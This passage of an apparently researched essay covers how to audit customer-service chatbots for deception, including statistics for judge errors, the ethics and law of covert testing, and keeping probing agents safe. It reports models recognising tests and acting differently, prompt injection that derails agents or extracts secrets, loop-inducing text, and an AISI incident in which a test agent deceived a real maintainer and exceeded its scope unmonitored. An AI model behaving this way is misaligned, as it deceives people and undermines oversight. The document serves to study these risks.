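Grok 4.5 thus scored from 1.3 to 9.1 for the same behaviour. Unexpectedly, the transcripts seem to have taught the auditors what sort of trap to build, but little about the particular target. Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditors only the benchmark's abstract. With a different description of reward hacking, the transcripts no longer raised the scores. Neither resource had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours.

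The judges rated most scenarios fairly realistic from the start, so the codebase had little room to improve them. In the reward-hacking audits with Grok 4.5 as auditor, realism rose from 6.8 to 8.3 for one target and from 6.3 to 7.5 for the other. Reward hacking also fell most in those audits. Models may behave better in realistic settings, or an auditor working from a real codebase may have less freedom to set a trap. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the judges agreed very little about realism.

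Slater and colleagues also lost data because models refused to take part. In the harmful-compliance audits, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk unless it had the codebase. The researchers excluded all combinations with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, half of those planned, from their analysis of harmful compliance. A probing agent could similarly refuse to play a customer who threatens or lies. Dropping those conversations would limit the results to customers the agent was willing to play.

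### Pushing for a lie

The wording of a probe can affect how often a bot gives a false answer. Suppose one customer asks an airline's bot, "Can I get my money back?" and another writes, "My sister says it's refundable, so please just confirm that and I'll book." A false yes to the second customer is still false, but the customer pushed for it. A study that uses only the second message measures how the bot reacts to pressure. Entrapment law similarly distinguishes offering an opportunity from inducing a crime, but the problem here is that the researcher may mistake the result for how often the bot misleads customers who simply ask.

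A consumer regulator who wants to know how many people a bot misleads needs its prevalence, the share of ordinary conversations that contain a misleading answer. An operator deciding whether a bot is ready to launch may care more about its susceptibility, or how often it misleads under a specified kind of pressure. The two measures can rank bots in opposite orders. Suppose, for example, that there are two bots and that one customer in 100 pushes for a particular answer.

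| | Misleads customers who push | Misleads other customers | Misleads customers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 30% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Bot B | 10% | 3% | 3.1% |

Bot A looks three times as bad as Bot B in a pressure test, but Bot B misleads more than twice as many customers. ASSERT's briefs all contain some form of pressure or reliance, so GPT-5.5's failure rate of 18% is closer to a measure of susceptibility than of prevalence. Fogliato and colleagues say that estimating prevalence would require data from real use.

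In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the reply to a user's message and had a newer model write its own. They then compared the rate of bad behaviour in those replies with the rate after the newer model's release. For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which it had picked because they had caused trouble before, got 7 of 13 right, close to chance. Thirteen cases are few, and OpenAI was assessing its own method, but the result suggests that a set of difficult questions is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is becoming more common.

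Outside researchers can't sample a shop's chats, but they can at least tell the probing agent not to push. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an LLM takes over the user's side of an existing conversation. Its instructions describe its role as "PASSIVE OBSERVATION" and limit it to actions that fit the earlier messages.

Researchers who want to study pressure need a comparison without it. In AgentDecept, a set of simulated office and shopping tasks, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had been deceptive after receiving an order from someone in authority at the start. When they delayed the order until the second turn, the model was deceptive in 12 of 23 judged runs. Some of that drop was expected, because they had selected the tasks for earlier deception. When they scheduled the order for turn 15, six runs were deceptive,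 but the order never arrived in four of them, so it would be wrong to attribute all six to the order based on the schedule alone.

Even a probing agent that never pushes may behave differently from a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 LLM-simulated users on the same customer-service benchmark. The simulated users were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were also politer than people and asked more questions. These differences could bias a measured deception rate in either direction, because a polite customer may give a bot less reason to make things up, but more questions give it more chances to get something wrong.

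### When the bot recognises a test

Scammers who suspect a decoy stop engaging to save time, but an AI model that recognises a test is more likely to continue and behave differently. It may behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it infers that a simulation has no real consequences.

Models have become fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which models sorted 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. The best score was 0.83. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. On *EvalDetectBench*'s own 746 transcripts, 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

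These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not how often it considers unprompted whether it is being tested, or whether it acts on the answer. According to Li and colleagues, the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training in 2025. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a detectable difference between test prompts and real ones in the internal activity of all six models it examined.

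The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make the model less likely to mention being tested. In some cases the model then took more harmful actions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews similar experiments, in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models. In one, adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

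Live probing should make the agent less likely to recognise a test, because the shop's instructions, stock and order system are all real. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read full transcripts and classify each as a test or not. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, and a customer's question about a late parcel would contain none of them.

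But real people wrote the user messages in the ChatGPT conversations, while a probing agent has to write its own. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests were largely students' homework and users casually trying out the model. An agent with a list of awkward questions could easily resemble those users. Its style may also reveal that it is a model. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that LLMs can partly identify which family of models they are talking to, especially their own, and may adapt to it.

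If researchers know which model the bot runs on, they can check whether it could recognize their probes. They mix the probes with real customer chats and ask a separate copy of the model to pick out the tests. If the copy does no better than chance, recognition is unlikely to explain the results. If the copy does well, the bot may still have behaved normally, but the researchers can't assume it did.

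### What a clean record proves

Suppose a probing agent holds 300 independent conversations with a bot and finds no deceptive reply. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1%. Dividing three by the number of conversations approximates this limit, giving 3% after 100 conversations and 0.3% after 1,000.

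Some kinds of deception are much rarer than that. Williams and colleagues found that in about 35 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. A researcher would need about 8,500 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

The limit also holds only if the judge misses nothing. With no flags in 300 conversations, the limit is about 1.25% if the judge catches 80% of deceptive replies and 5% if it catches 20%.

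A detection rate of one in five occurs in practice. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore. Both an automated check and human reviewers assessed test conversations with the agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check marked none as failures, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

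The LLM judge was responsible for less of the problem than these figures suggest. In 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about problems with the customer's basket or order confirmation, and it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the rubric had no category for such problems. The judge's scores also didn't affect whether a conversation passed. The judge still struggled with problems that only show up across several turns, such as a bot giving different answers about a refund on different days.

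### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

False alarms matter more when deception is rare. Suppose a bot deceives the probing agent in 2% of conversations, and the judge catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 conversations, the counts would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

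The judge reports a rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true one, and only a quarter of its flags are right. If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can recover the true rate with the formula that served earlier for estimating how many scammers are automated:

(reported rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (6.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 2%

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The correction depends on the judge's error rates, which people have to measure by labelling a sample of conversations. Suppose they label 200 conversations as honest, and the judge flagged ten of those. The measured false-flag rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2.7% to 9%. The corrected rate of deception could then be from zero to almost 5%. If the judge flags nothing,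 the formula gives a negative rate, which is useless.

Comparing two bots is riskier still. Suppose Bot C deceives in 2% of conversations and Bot D in 4%. The judge catches 80% of the deceptive conversations from each bot, but wrongly flags 5% of C's honest conversations and only 2% of D's, perhaps because D writes shorter answers. The reported rates are 6.5% for C and 5.1% for D, so D looks more honest although it deceives twice as often. Researchers who measured the judge's errors on C alone and applied them to both bots would get 2% for C and 0.2% for D, which widens the gap in the wrong direction.

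Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. When LLMs judged two models' answers to biology questions, one judge had a 38-point gap between its catch rate and its false-flag rate on one model's answers, but only a 9-point gap on the other's. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately for each model and treating every estimate with caution when the gap between the two rates is small.

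It is often simpler to have people read every conversation the judge flagged, plus a random sample of those it passed. In the example with 10,000 conversations, they would find that 160 of the 650 flags were right, and they could use the sample to estimate how many cases the judge missed (the true number is 40). With 300 conversations, they would have only about 20 flags to read.

### Repeated chats and silent updates

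All of this arithmetic treats the conversations as independent. Fresh chats are close to independent if the aim is to learn how one bot answers one question this week. They aren't if the aim is to learn how often the bot misleads in general, because every chat that repeats a question depends on the same instructions and the same refund page. If *n* conversations come in groups of *m*, and the correlation within a group is *r*, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

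*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With ten questions, 30 chats each and a correlation of 0.5 between chats on the same question, the 300 chats give about as much information as 19 independent ones. If none of them is deceptive, the upper limit on the deception rate is around 14% instead of 1%. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs out of 472 in AgentDecept, which would put its upper limit near 0.6% if the runs were independent. But the 477 test cases came from 257 original tasks, so the real limit is somewhat higher.

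The cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it when measuring how often reviewers of 82 scientific papers made similar points, as judged by an LLM. The researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, and kept all of each paper's comparisons together. They also drew new values for the judge's error rates, applied the correction and repeated the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave the range of uncertainty. In a study of many shops, researchers would draw whole shops instead of papers. With only one shop, they could draw whole questions, but the result would not apply to other shops.

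The bot may also change during the study. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use in ChatGPT than it changed when the next model replaced it, partly because OpenAI kept updating the instructions. A shop can also update its bot's instructions without telling anyone. If the bot deceives in 4% of conversations before an update and in none afterwards, a study split evenly between the two periods will report 2%, which is wrong for both.

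Testing one shop per week would make such changes hard to tell apart from differences between shops. It is better to probe all the shops every day in random order, and to repeat a few fixed questions throughout. If the answers to those questions change suddenly, the researchers can analyse the periods before and after the change separately. The judge model may change too, so each week they should also have it reread the same batch of old transcripts and check whether its verdicts shift.

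## Who could be wronged by covert tests of a lawful AI service?

Probing every shop every day improves the statistics, but it also means deceiving companies that have given no reason for suspicion. At least two of the five premises that support deceiving a scammer don't hold here, because the shop didn't open with a lie and probably isn't a criminal.

The other premises still hold, but less strongly. A single chat poses little risk to a shop, but a published report can drive customers away. The findings can still protect people, since customers who know that a bot gives wrong information about refunds can check before they pay. But researchers may be able to use an honest method instead, by asking the operator for its logs. They can call deception necessary only if they have asked or have good reason to expect a refusal.

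The best replacement for the missing premises is that the service is open to the public. A company that puts a chat window on its website invites questions from anyone, including people who will never buy anything, and mystery shoppers rely on that invitation. Civil-rights groups have long tested for discrimination similarly, by sending testers who differ in race but have otherwise similar profiles and comparing the answers they get. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue under the Fair Housing Act over a false statement that no apartments were available, even if she had never meant to rent one. The case concerns housing law and doesn't license covert testing in general, but it shows that a false answer can still be unlawful when the person asking is only posing as a customer.

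### Who pays for a test

The operator pays for the computing behind each chat, which usually costs very little. Employees' time is more expensive. If researchers hold 300 chats with one shop and the bot hands 10% of them to an employee for eight minutes each, the employee spends four hours on them. Over a month, that is about one handed-off chat a day, but in a single evening it could keep real customers waiting. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (2023) used software to sign up for accounts on a large number of websites, with at most one attempt per site every half hour to limit the burden.

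If an employee takes over from the bot, the researchers are then deceiving and recording a person. If they publish the conversation and name the company, a manager may work out who wrote the answer. The simplest precaution is for the probing agent to end the chat politely once a person joins, and for the researchers to delete whatever that person wrote. But then they won't learn whether employees correct the bot's mistakes.

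Checking whether a refund arrives requires a real order, which can affect people outside the company. On a marketplace, the goods may belong to a small seller, who can't sell an item while a researcher has it and may have to discount it afterwards. Researchers should therefore buy common items that the retailer itself sells, pay in full and follow the returns policy. What researchers say during the test can also cause harm. Saying "Dana in your Leeds branch promised me a refund" could get a real employee into trouble, so a claim that identifies nobody, such as "My sister says it's refundable", is safer.

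Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to protect bystanders when they tested hiring websites for discrimination. They would post fictitious jobs and job seekers and state in each posting or profile that it wasn't real, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Real employers could read the note, and a ranking algorithm would presumably ignore it. This precaution wouldn't work in a test of an LLM, because the LLM would read the note too.

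Writers on these studies rarely ask whether the AI itself could be wronged. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) treated comments by AI accounts as "non-human" posts that needed no ethics review. Their ethical concerns are about the people such accounts address.

### Emails that looked like legal threats

In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities studied how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy laws, which let people ask what data a company holds about them. Teixeira, Mayer and Acar (2021) explain in *Princeton-Radboud Study on Privacy Law Implementation* that their software took sites from a list of popular websites and from lists of third-party trackers, then looked for an email address for such requests. It sent a message describing the study if the address was fairly likely to be right, and one or several emails from simulated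 users if the address was more certain. Princeton's review board decided that this was not human-subjects research. According to the researchers, this was because they were studying websites' policies and did not ask for personal information.

But people had to read the emails. In *Dealing with Princeton's flawed privacy research*, the owner of a hobby website describes receiving one that cited California's civil code and demanded a reply within 45 days. The site ranked only about 350,000th on the list of "popular" sites, and the owner feared having to defend it in court. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests* (2021) that several recipients consulted outside lawyers.

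The Princeton researchers compared their method to secret shopping. Jeff Kosseff, a law professor quoted by Boing Boing in *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021), objected that many businesses would need costly legal advice to answer the study's emails. Unlike a secret shopper's routine questions, the emails raised a legal question that some recipients had never considered, and set a deadline for the answer.

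The team stopped sending emails on 15 December. Three days later Mayer, who led the study, apologised that the emails had come across "as security risks or legal threats". The team then wrote to recipients that they could disregard the emails, and deleted all the responses at the end of the month.

The deception may not even have produced good data. The hobby-site owner suspected that many recipients wrote a privacy policy only because they got the email. If so, the study would have recorded policies that it had caused. On 14 December, the team also sent an honest version, which identified the senders as researchers and asked about the same laws (Princeton University, 2021). If the team had randomly assigned websites to the honest or the simulated version, it could have learned whether the pretence changed the answers. Instead, it chose the version based on the software's confidence in the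 address.

Mishcon de Reya also pointed out that fake requests can harm strangers, because businesses that learn to ignore them may ignore genuine ones too. Similarly, a shop that expects researchers to probe its bot could start demanding proof of purchase before answering anyone.

Other researchers have since studied the same kind of rights more carefully. In *Lessons in VCR Repair* (2023), people who wanted to know what information companies held about them made real requests through the companies' own procedures. The team asked no legal questions and avoided anything that sounded like a threat. In *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), the lead researcher used their own identity, which avoided deception but gave up some of their privacy.

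*Let My Data Go* (2026) used two invented people, after checking that neither matched anyone living or dead. The study contacted each data broker only once per type of request and did not make up social security numbers or identity cards. This restraint limited the results. Of the 213 exclusions from the test of deletion requests, 85 were because a broker asked for too much personal information, so the study covers the most demanding brokers least well.

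Review boards decided that none of these privacy studies, including Princeton's, involved human subjects, so that ruling doesn't show whether a study is harmless. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) generally counts studies that email website operators as human-subjects research if they deceive the recipients, and says researchers should normally debrief everyone afterwards. This stricter rule is better for testing bots whenever an employee may end up in the conversation.

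### Undisclosed AI in a debate forum

On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers had AI accounts reply to posts there without disclosing that they were AI. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, describes three kinds of reply. Some used only the post. Others also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which an LLM had guessed from their earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

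The forum's moderators report in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed used an LLM to classify 1,532 of the AI's comments, and it labelled 43% of them as claiming some identity or personal experience.

The researchers wrote that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. But according to the university's statement in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. The moderators add that the committee had authorised arguments based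 on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators filed a complaint, then informed users on 26 April 2025. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, because it considered the insights important and the risks minimal. As the criticism grew, Reddit said it would make formal legal demands. The researchers apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data.

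The moderators objected that such experiments affect communities as well as individuals. The harm to any one user may well have been small, but Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), doubted whether people would still trust that they were arguing with humans. Asking individual posters for consent would not have solved this problem, since thousands of others read the same threads.

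The findings were also weaker than they looked. AI replies received deltas between 9% and 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human replies. But the researchers excluded 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because those posts had since been deleted. If unpersuaded people were more likely to delete their posts, the rates for AI are too high.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) used a more honest design, in which participants agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, although the persuasion itself was covert. Volunteers who know this may be warier than other people, but only they bear the risk.

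A test of a shop's bot usually deceives only software, so neither case is a close match. The Princeton case is most relevant when a question reaches an employee or sounds like a legal demand. The Zurich case is a warning about testing bots in group chats and forums, where other people would read and might believe the probing agent's invented story.

### Terms of service and computer-crime law

Many websites' terms of service prohibit false information, fake accounts or automated access. Breaking these terms can be a breach of contract, and American researchers also worried that it might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The act punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond their authorised access. Wilson, Mislove and others challenged the law in 2016, arguing that it restricted their freedom of speech.

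In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the district court ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms isn't a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a user accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password meant to keep them out. Testers who log in with accounts they created haven't done that. The court wrote that treating violations of terms as crimes could turn "each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Because this reading of the Act settled the case, the court didn't decide the free speech claim.

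Even after the ruling, a company can sue testers for breach of contract or close their accounts. The court didn't decide whether testers may use a real business's credentials, or whether a company can withdraw permission by sending them a letter. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) notes that courts outside the District of Columbia don't have to follow the ruling.

Two later developments help testers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, although it left open whether a contract alone could put part of a computer off limits. In 2022, the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people merely for creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites that prohibit them. But a tester whose agent keeps getting around a shop's blocks after the shop has told the tester to stop is in a much weaker legal position than one whose agent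 only breaks the shop's terms of use.

AI developers have their own terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that developers voluntarily commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical one, which would stop developers from closing those researchers' accounts. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

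In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) introduced a version for its customers. Those that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim. It is voluntary and covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so even if a shop adopts it, researchers could still lose access to the model that runs their probing agent. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's usage policies require people to disclose when users are dealing with an automated system. A probing agent that runs on an OpenAI model and keeps chatting with an employee might break that rule.

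### Must a bot admit to being one?

Several laws now require some bots to disclose that they are AI.

| Law | In force since | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | Providers must design AI that deals directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| California's bot law | July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote |
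| California's companion-chatbot law | January 2026 | Operators must disclose the AI if a reasonable person would take it for a human |
| Utah's AI law | May 2024, amended 2025 | A business must disclose the AI if a consumer clearly asks |
| Maine's chatbot law | September 2025 | A business must disclose a chatbot that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human |

These laws give researchers a standard for judging a bot's answers. For example, if a bank's bot in Utah denies being an AI to a customer who asks directly, researchers can report a probable breach without working out what the model intended. They would still have to check that an AI wrote the denial.

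The same laws could apply to the probing agent when it reaches a human. The EU's Act exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which should cover many university studies but perhaps not a commercial testing firm. California's bot law is unlikely to apply to a tester who isn't trying to sell anything or influence a vote. A bill in the US Senate, S.3495, would require disclosure when AI imitates a human in phone calls or text messages. It had been introduced but not passed as of February 2026, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Without an exemption for research, the bill could rule out covert tests by phone.

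Regulators often have clearer authority than researchers to test covertly. EU law, for instance, requires member states to let their consumer-protection authorities make test purchases, under a cover identity where necessary. Researchers who work with such a regulator can rely on its public mandate instead of deciding for themselves that their study justifies deception.

### Asking first, telling afterwards or staying silent

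| When the operator learns of the test | Cost in validity | Cost in fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Beforehand, and consents | Companies with poor bots may refuse, and others may improve theirs for the test | Very low for the operator, but employees may still not know |
| Afterwards | Low, unless companies can withdraw poor results | The operator had no choice, but can correct mistakes and fix the bot |
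| Never | Lowest in repeated studies, but factual errors may go unnoticed | The operator can't reply, and its customers may go on receiving wrong answers |

Refusals can distort the results badly. Suppose researchers ask 200 shops for permission to test their bots and 40 agree. If those 40 bots mislead 2% of customers on average and the other 160 mislead 8%, the study will report 2% when the average across all the shops is 6.8%. Consent works better for studying why bots mislead customers, because a cooperating operator can provide its logs and instructions. To keep the bot's behaviour normal, the operator could agree to tests at any time over six months without learning the dates or questions.

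*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes a study in which researchers warned website owners about a potentially costly legal problem on their sites. The first two messages didn't mention the study, but the researchers later disclosed it to every owner they had contacted, and removed the four who asked to be removed. Letting people withdraw in this way is right for individuals, but a large retailer with the same option would probably use it only when its bot performed badly. A fairer rule would let companies correct facts and have employees' messages deleted, but not veto the result.

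For most outside research on large companies, the best compromise is to tell the operator about the test afterwards. Never telling the operator is harder to justify, because it can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. Regulators may need to stay silent during an investigation, but academics rarely have as good a reason. They can disclose that they tested the bot and still keep their exact questions secret for a follow-up study.

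### Naming the company

The Princeton team promised not to name any website, which was sensible because it had contacted many small sites. But customers can't avoid a misleading bot if they don't know which bank runs it. Naming a large company is reasonable when people have checked every answer reported as misleading against the policy in force that day, and when the finding doesn't depend on the choice of judge model. Researchers should also correct the rate of misleading answers for the judge's errors before publishing it with the company's name.

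Before publication, researchers should send the company the relevant transcripts, their dates and the documents used to check them. The company may be able to show that a page was out of date or that an employee wrote the answer. Researchers should correct such mistakes and print any remaining disagreement alongside the finding. Without this step, the two sides argue in public. PYMNTS reported on a published audit of websites' compliance with California's privacy law, whose author told journalists that the idea he had misunderstood anything was "a demonstrable falsehood".

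A few weeks' notice before publication is probably enough if a bot gives wrong answers about refunds, but if it gives dangerous advice, the researchers should tell the operator the same day. The operator may use the time to fix the bot, which helps customers, or to threaten a lawsuit. If the operator fixes the bot, the researchers should publish both the original result and the date of the repair.

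## Can the probing agent itself be kept from doing harm?

Consent and fair notice offer little protection if the probing agent does something its researchers didn't plan. An LLM that talks to strangers can harm them, the researchers, or third parties, and most of these harms can happen without malice on either side.

### How a conversation goes wrong

An LLM receives its researchers' instructions and the counterparty's messages as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. A prompt injection in a scammer's message can therefore make the agent abandon its script. The same weakness can expose private information. If the agent's instructions include the purpose of the study, a colleague's phone number or notes from another conversation, a friendly question may be enough to make the agent reveal them.

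LLMs also make up details they haven't been given. An agent asked for its address will produce a plausible one, which may be someone's real home. For this reason, Spokoyny and colleagues didn't let the LLM choose identifying details for CHATTERBOX's personas.

An agent can also do harm by being too agreeable. If a shop's bot asks "Shall I start your free trial?", an agent playing a pleasant customer may answer "Yes, please" and accept a contract, even if it has no way to pay. It may also accept a refund or credit that the researchers aren't entitled to. An agent told to keep the other side talking can make matters worse without breaking any rule. For example, a decoy that keeps promising to pay tomorrow may provoke a scammer into making threats.

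Finally, the agent may carry on after the conversation has stopped being useful, because the LLM also decides when to stop. *LoopTrap* (2026) showed that text an agent reads can make it treat a finished task as unfinished. Across eight agents, such text increased the number of steps 3.57-fold on average.

Two agents can keep each other going without such an attack, since each reply gives the other a new message to answer. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the exchange lasted at least nine days before the agents' owner stepped in. It used only about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), so the cost was small, but the task gave neither agent a stopping condition. In another apparent loop in the same study, a person was prompting the agents every few messages.

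### A system that weighs engagement against harm

*AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to build safety into the replies themselves. It presents a system for ordinary users of messaging apps that monitors a conversation for signs of a scam and, if the user agrees, answers the scammer in the user's place. Leaks are more serious here than in a research study because the agent is standing in for a real person.

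The system scores each incoming message for how much it resembles a scam. It combines these scores, either as a sum or as a moving average that favours recent messages, and adds a separate score for the whole conversation. If the total passes a threshold, it warns the user and offers to take over the conversation. The moving average is safer, because a sum keeps growing and a long innocent chat could cross the threshold. The system keeps scoring after it takes over. If the risk escalates or falls below a second threshold, it asks the user whether to continue, stop or report the scammer.

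For each reply, the LLM writes five candidates. Each gets an engagement score *E*, for how likely it is to keep the scammer talking, and a harm score *H*, for the risk of revealing personal information or helping the scam. Both run from 0 to 1. The system discards any candidate whose harm score exceeds a cut-off, which was 0.4 in the tests, and sends the one with the highest value of

*α* log(1 + *E*) − *γH*²

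The weights *α* and *γ* set the balance between engagement and safety. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the formula with *α* = 1, *γ* = 5 and natural logarithms, but they recommend *α* = 2, *γ* = 1 and base-10 logarithms, which makes a large difference.

| Candidate reply | *E* | *H* | Value in the illustration | Value with the recommended weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the scammer to explain the steps again | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
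| Offers to resend part of a bank account number | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| "Hmm, not sure." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With the recommended weights, the reply about the bank account scores four times as high as the dull but safe one. Only the cut-off stops the system from choosing it. Hossain and colleagues also describe an "adaptive" cut-off that always lets at least one reply through. If that means relaxing the cut-off when every candidate is risky, sending nothing would be safer.

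Raw conversations stay on the user's device. Each device trains its own copy of the model and sends the server only encrypted changes to that copy, which the server averages into a shared model. The device can add random noise to the changes, which makes it harder to reconstruct anyone's messages. This protects users from whoever runs the server, but not from the scammer, who receives the replies.

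Hossain and colleagues never tested their system on a real scammer. They tested detection on dialogues written by AI models, and tested replies on those dialogues and on archived scam-baiting transcripts, including the 254 conversations from Bajaj and Edwards's experiment. The system answered each recorded message, but its answers couldn't change the scammer's next one. The engagement scores of about 0.8 are therefore a model's predictions and don't show that any scammer stayed longer.

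Three student annotators compared replies from two versions of the system in 100 archived conversations. They rated the better version, built on a moderation model called MD-Judge, higher for realism (4.31 out of 5, against 3.92) and engagement (4.05, against 3.31). They judged 96% of its replies safe, compared with 92% for the other version. If each reply has a 4% chance of being unsafe and the errors are independent, about 31% of conversations with nine replies would still contain at least one unsafe reply.

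The detector also raised many false alarms. The MD-Judge version wrongly flagged 20% to 32% of innocent dialogues in three of the four test sets, and none in the fourth. Hossain and colleagues say a later change brought the rate below 20%. Much smaller neural networks trained on the same sets wrongly flagged less than 2%, so an LLM may be the wrong tool for deciding when to start.

The privacy results are hard to interpret. The headline figure, from a simulation with ten devices, is a personal-information risk of at most 0.0085. In the test on longer archived conversations, the MD-Judge version had an average risk score of 0.57, nearly 70 times as high and above the 0.4 cut-off. The two tests probably scored risk differently, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the system would protect a user in a long conversation. An LLM produced the scores, and the researchers checked that they rose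 with the sensitivity of the information but did not compare them with human labels.

Researchers who run a probing agent can protect privacy more simply by giving it no secrets. The agent can't reveal a phone number it never received, although it can still invent one.

### When a test agent reaches outsiders

The *Incident Report* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026 describes a cybersecurity test in which an AI agent contacted and deceived a real software maintainer, who refused its request. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI found no resulting harm.

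An agent that can reach outsiders may use that access for purposes its researchers never considered. AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and didn't expect them to act against people. Agents went beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Staff stopped everything within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier, and nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

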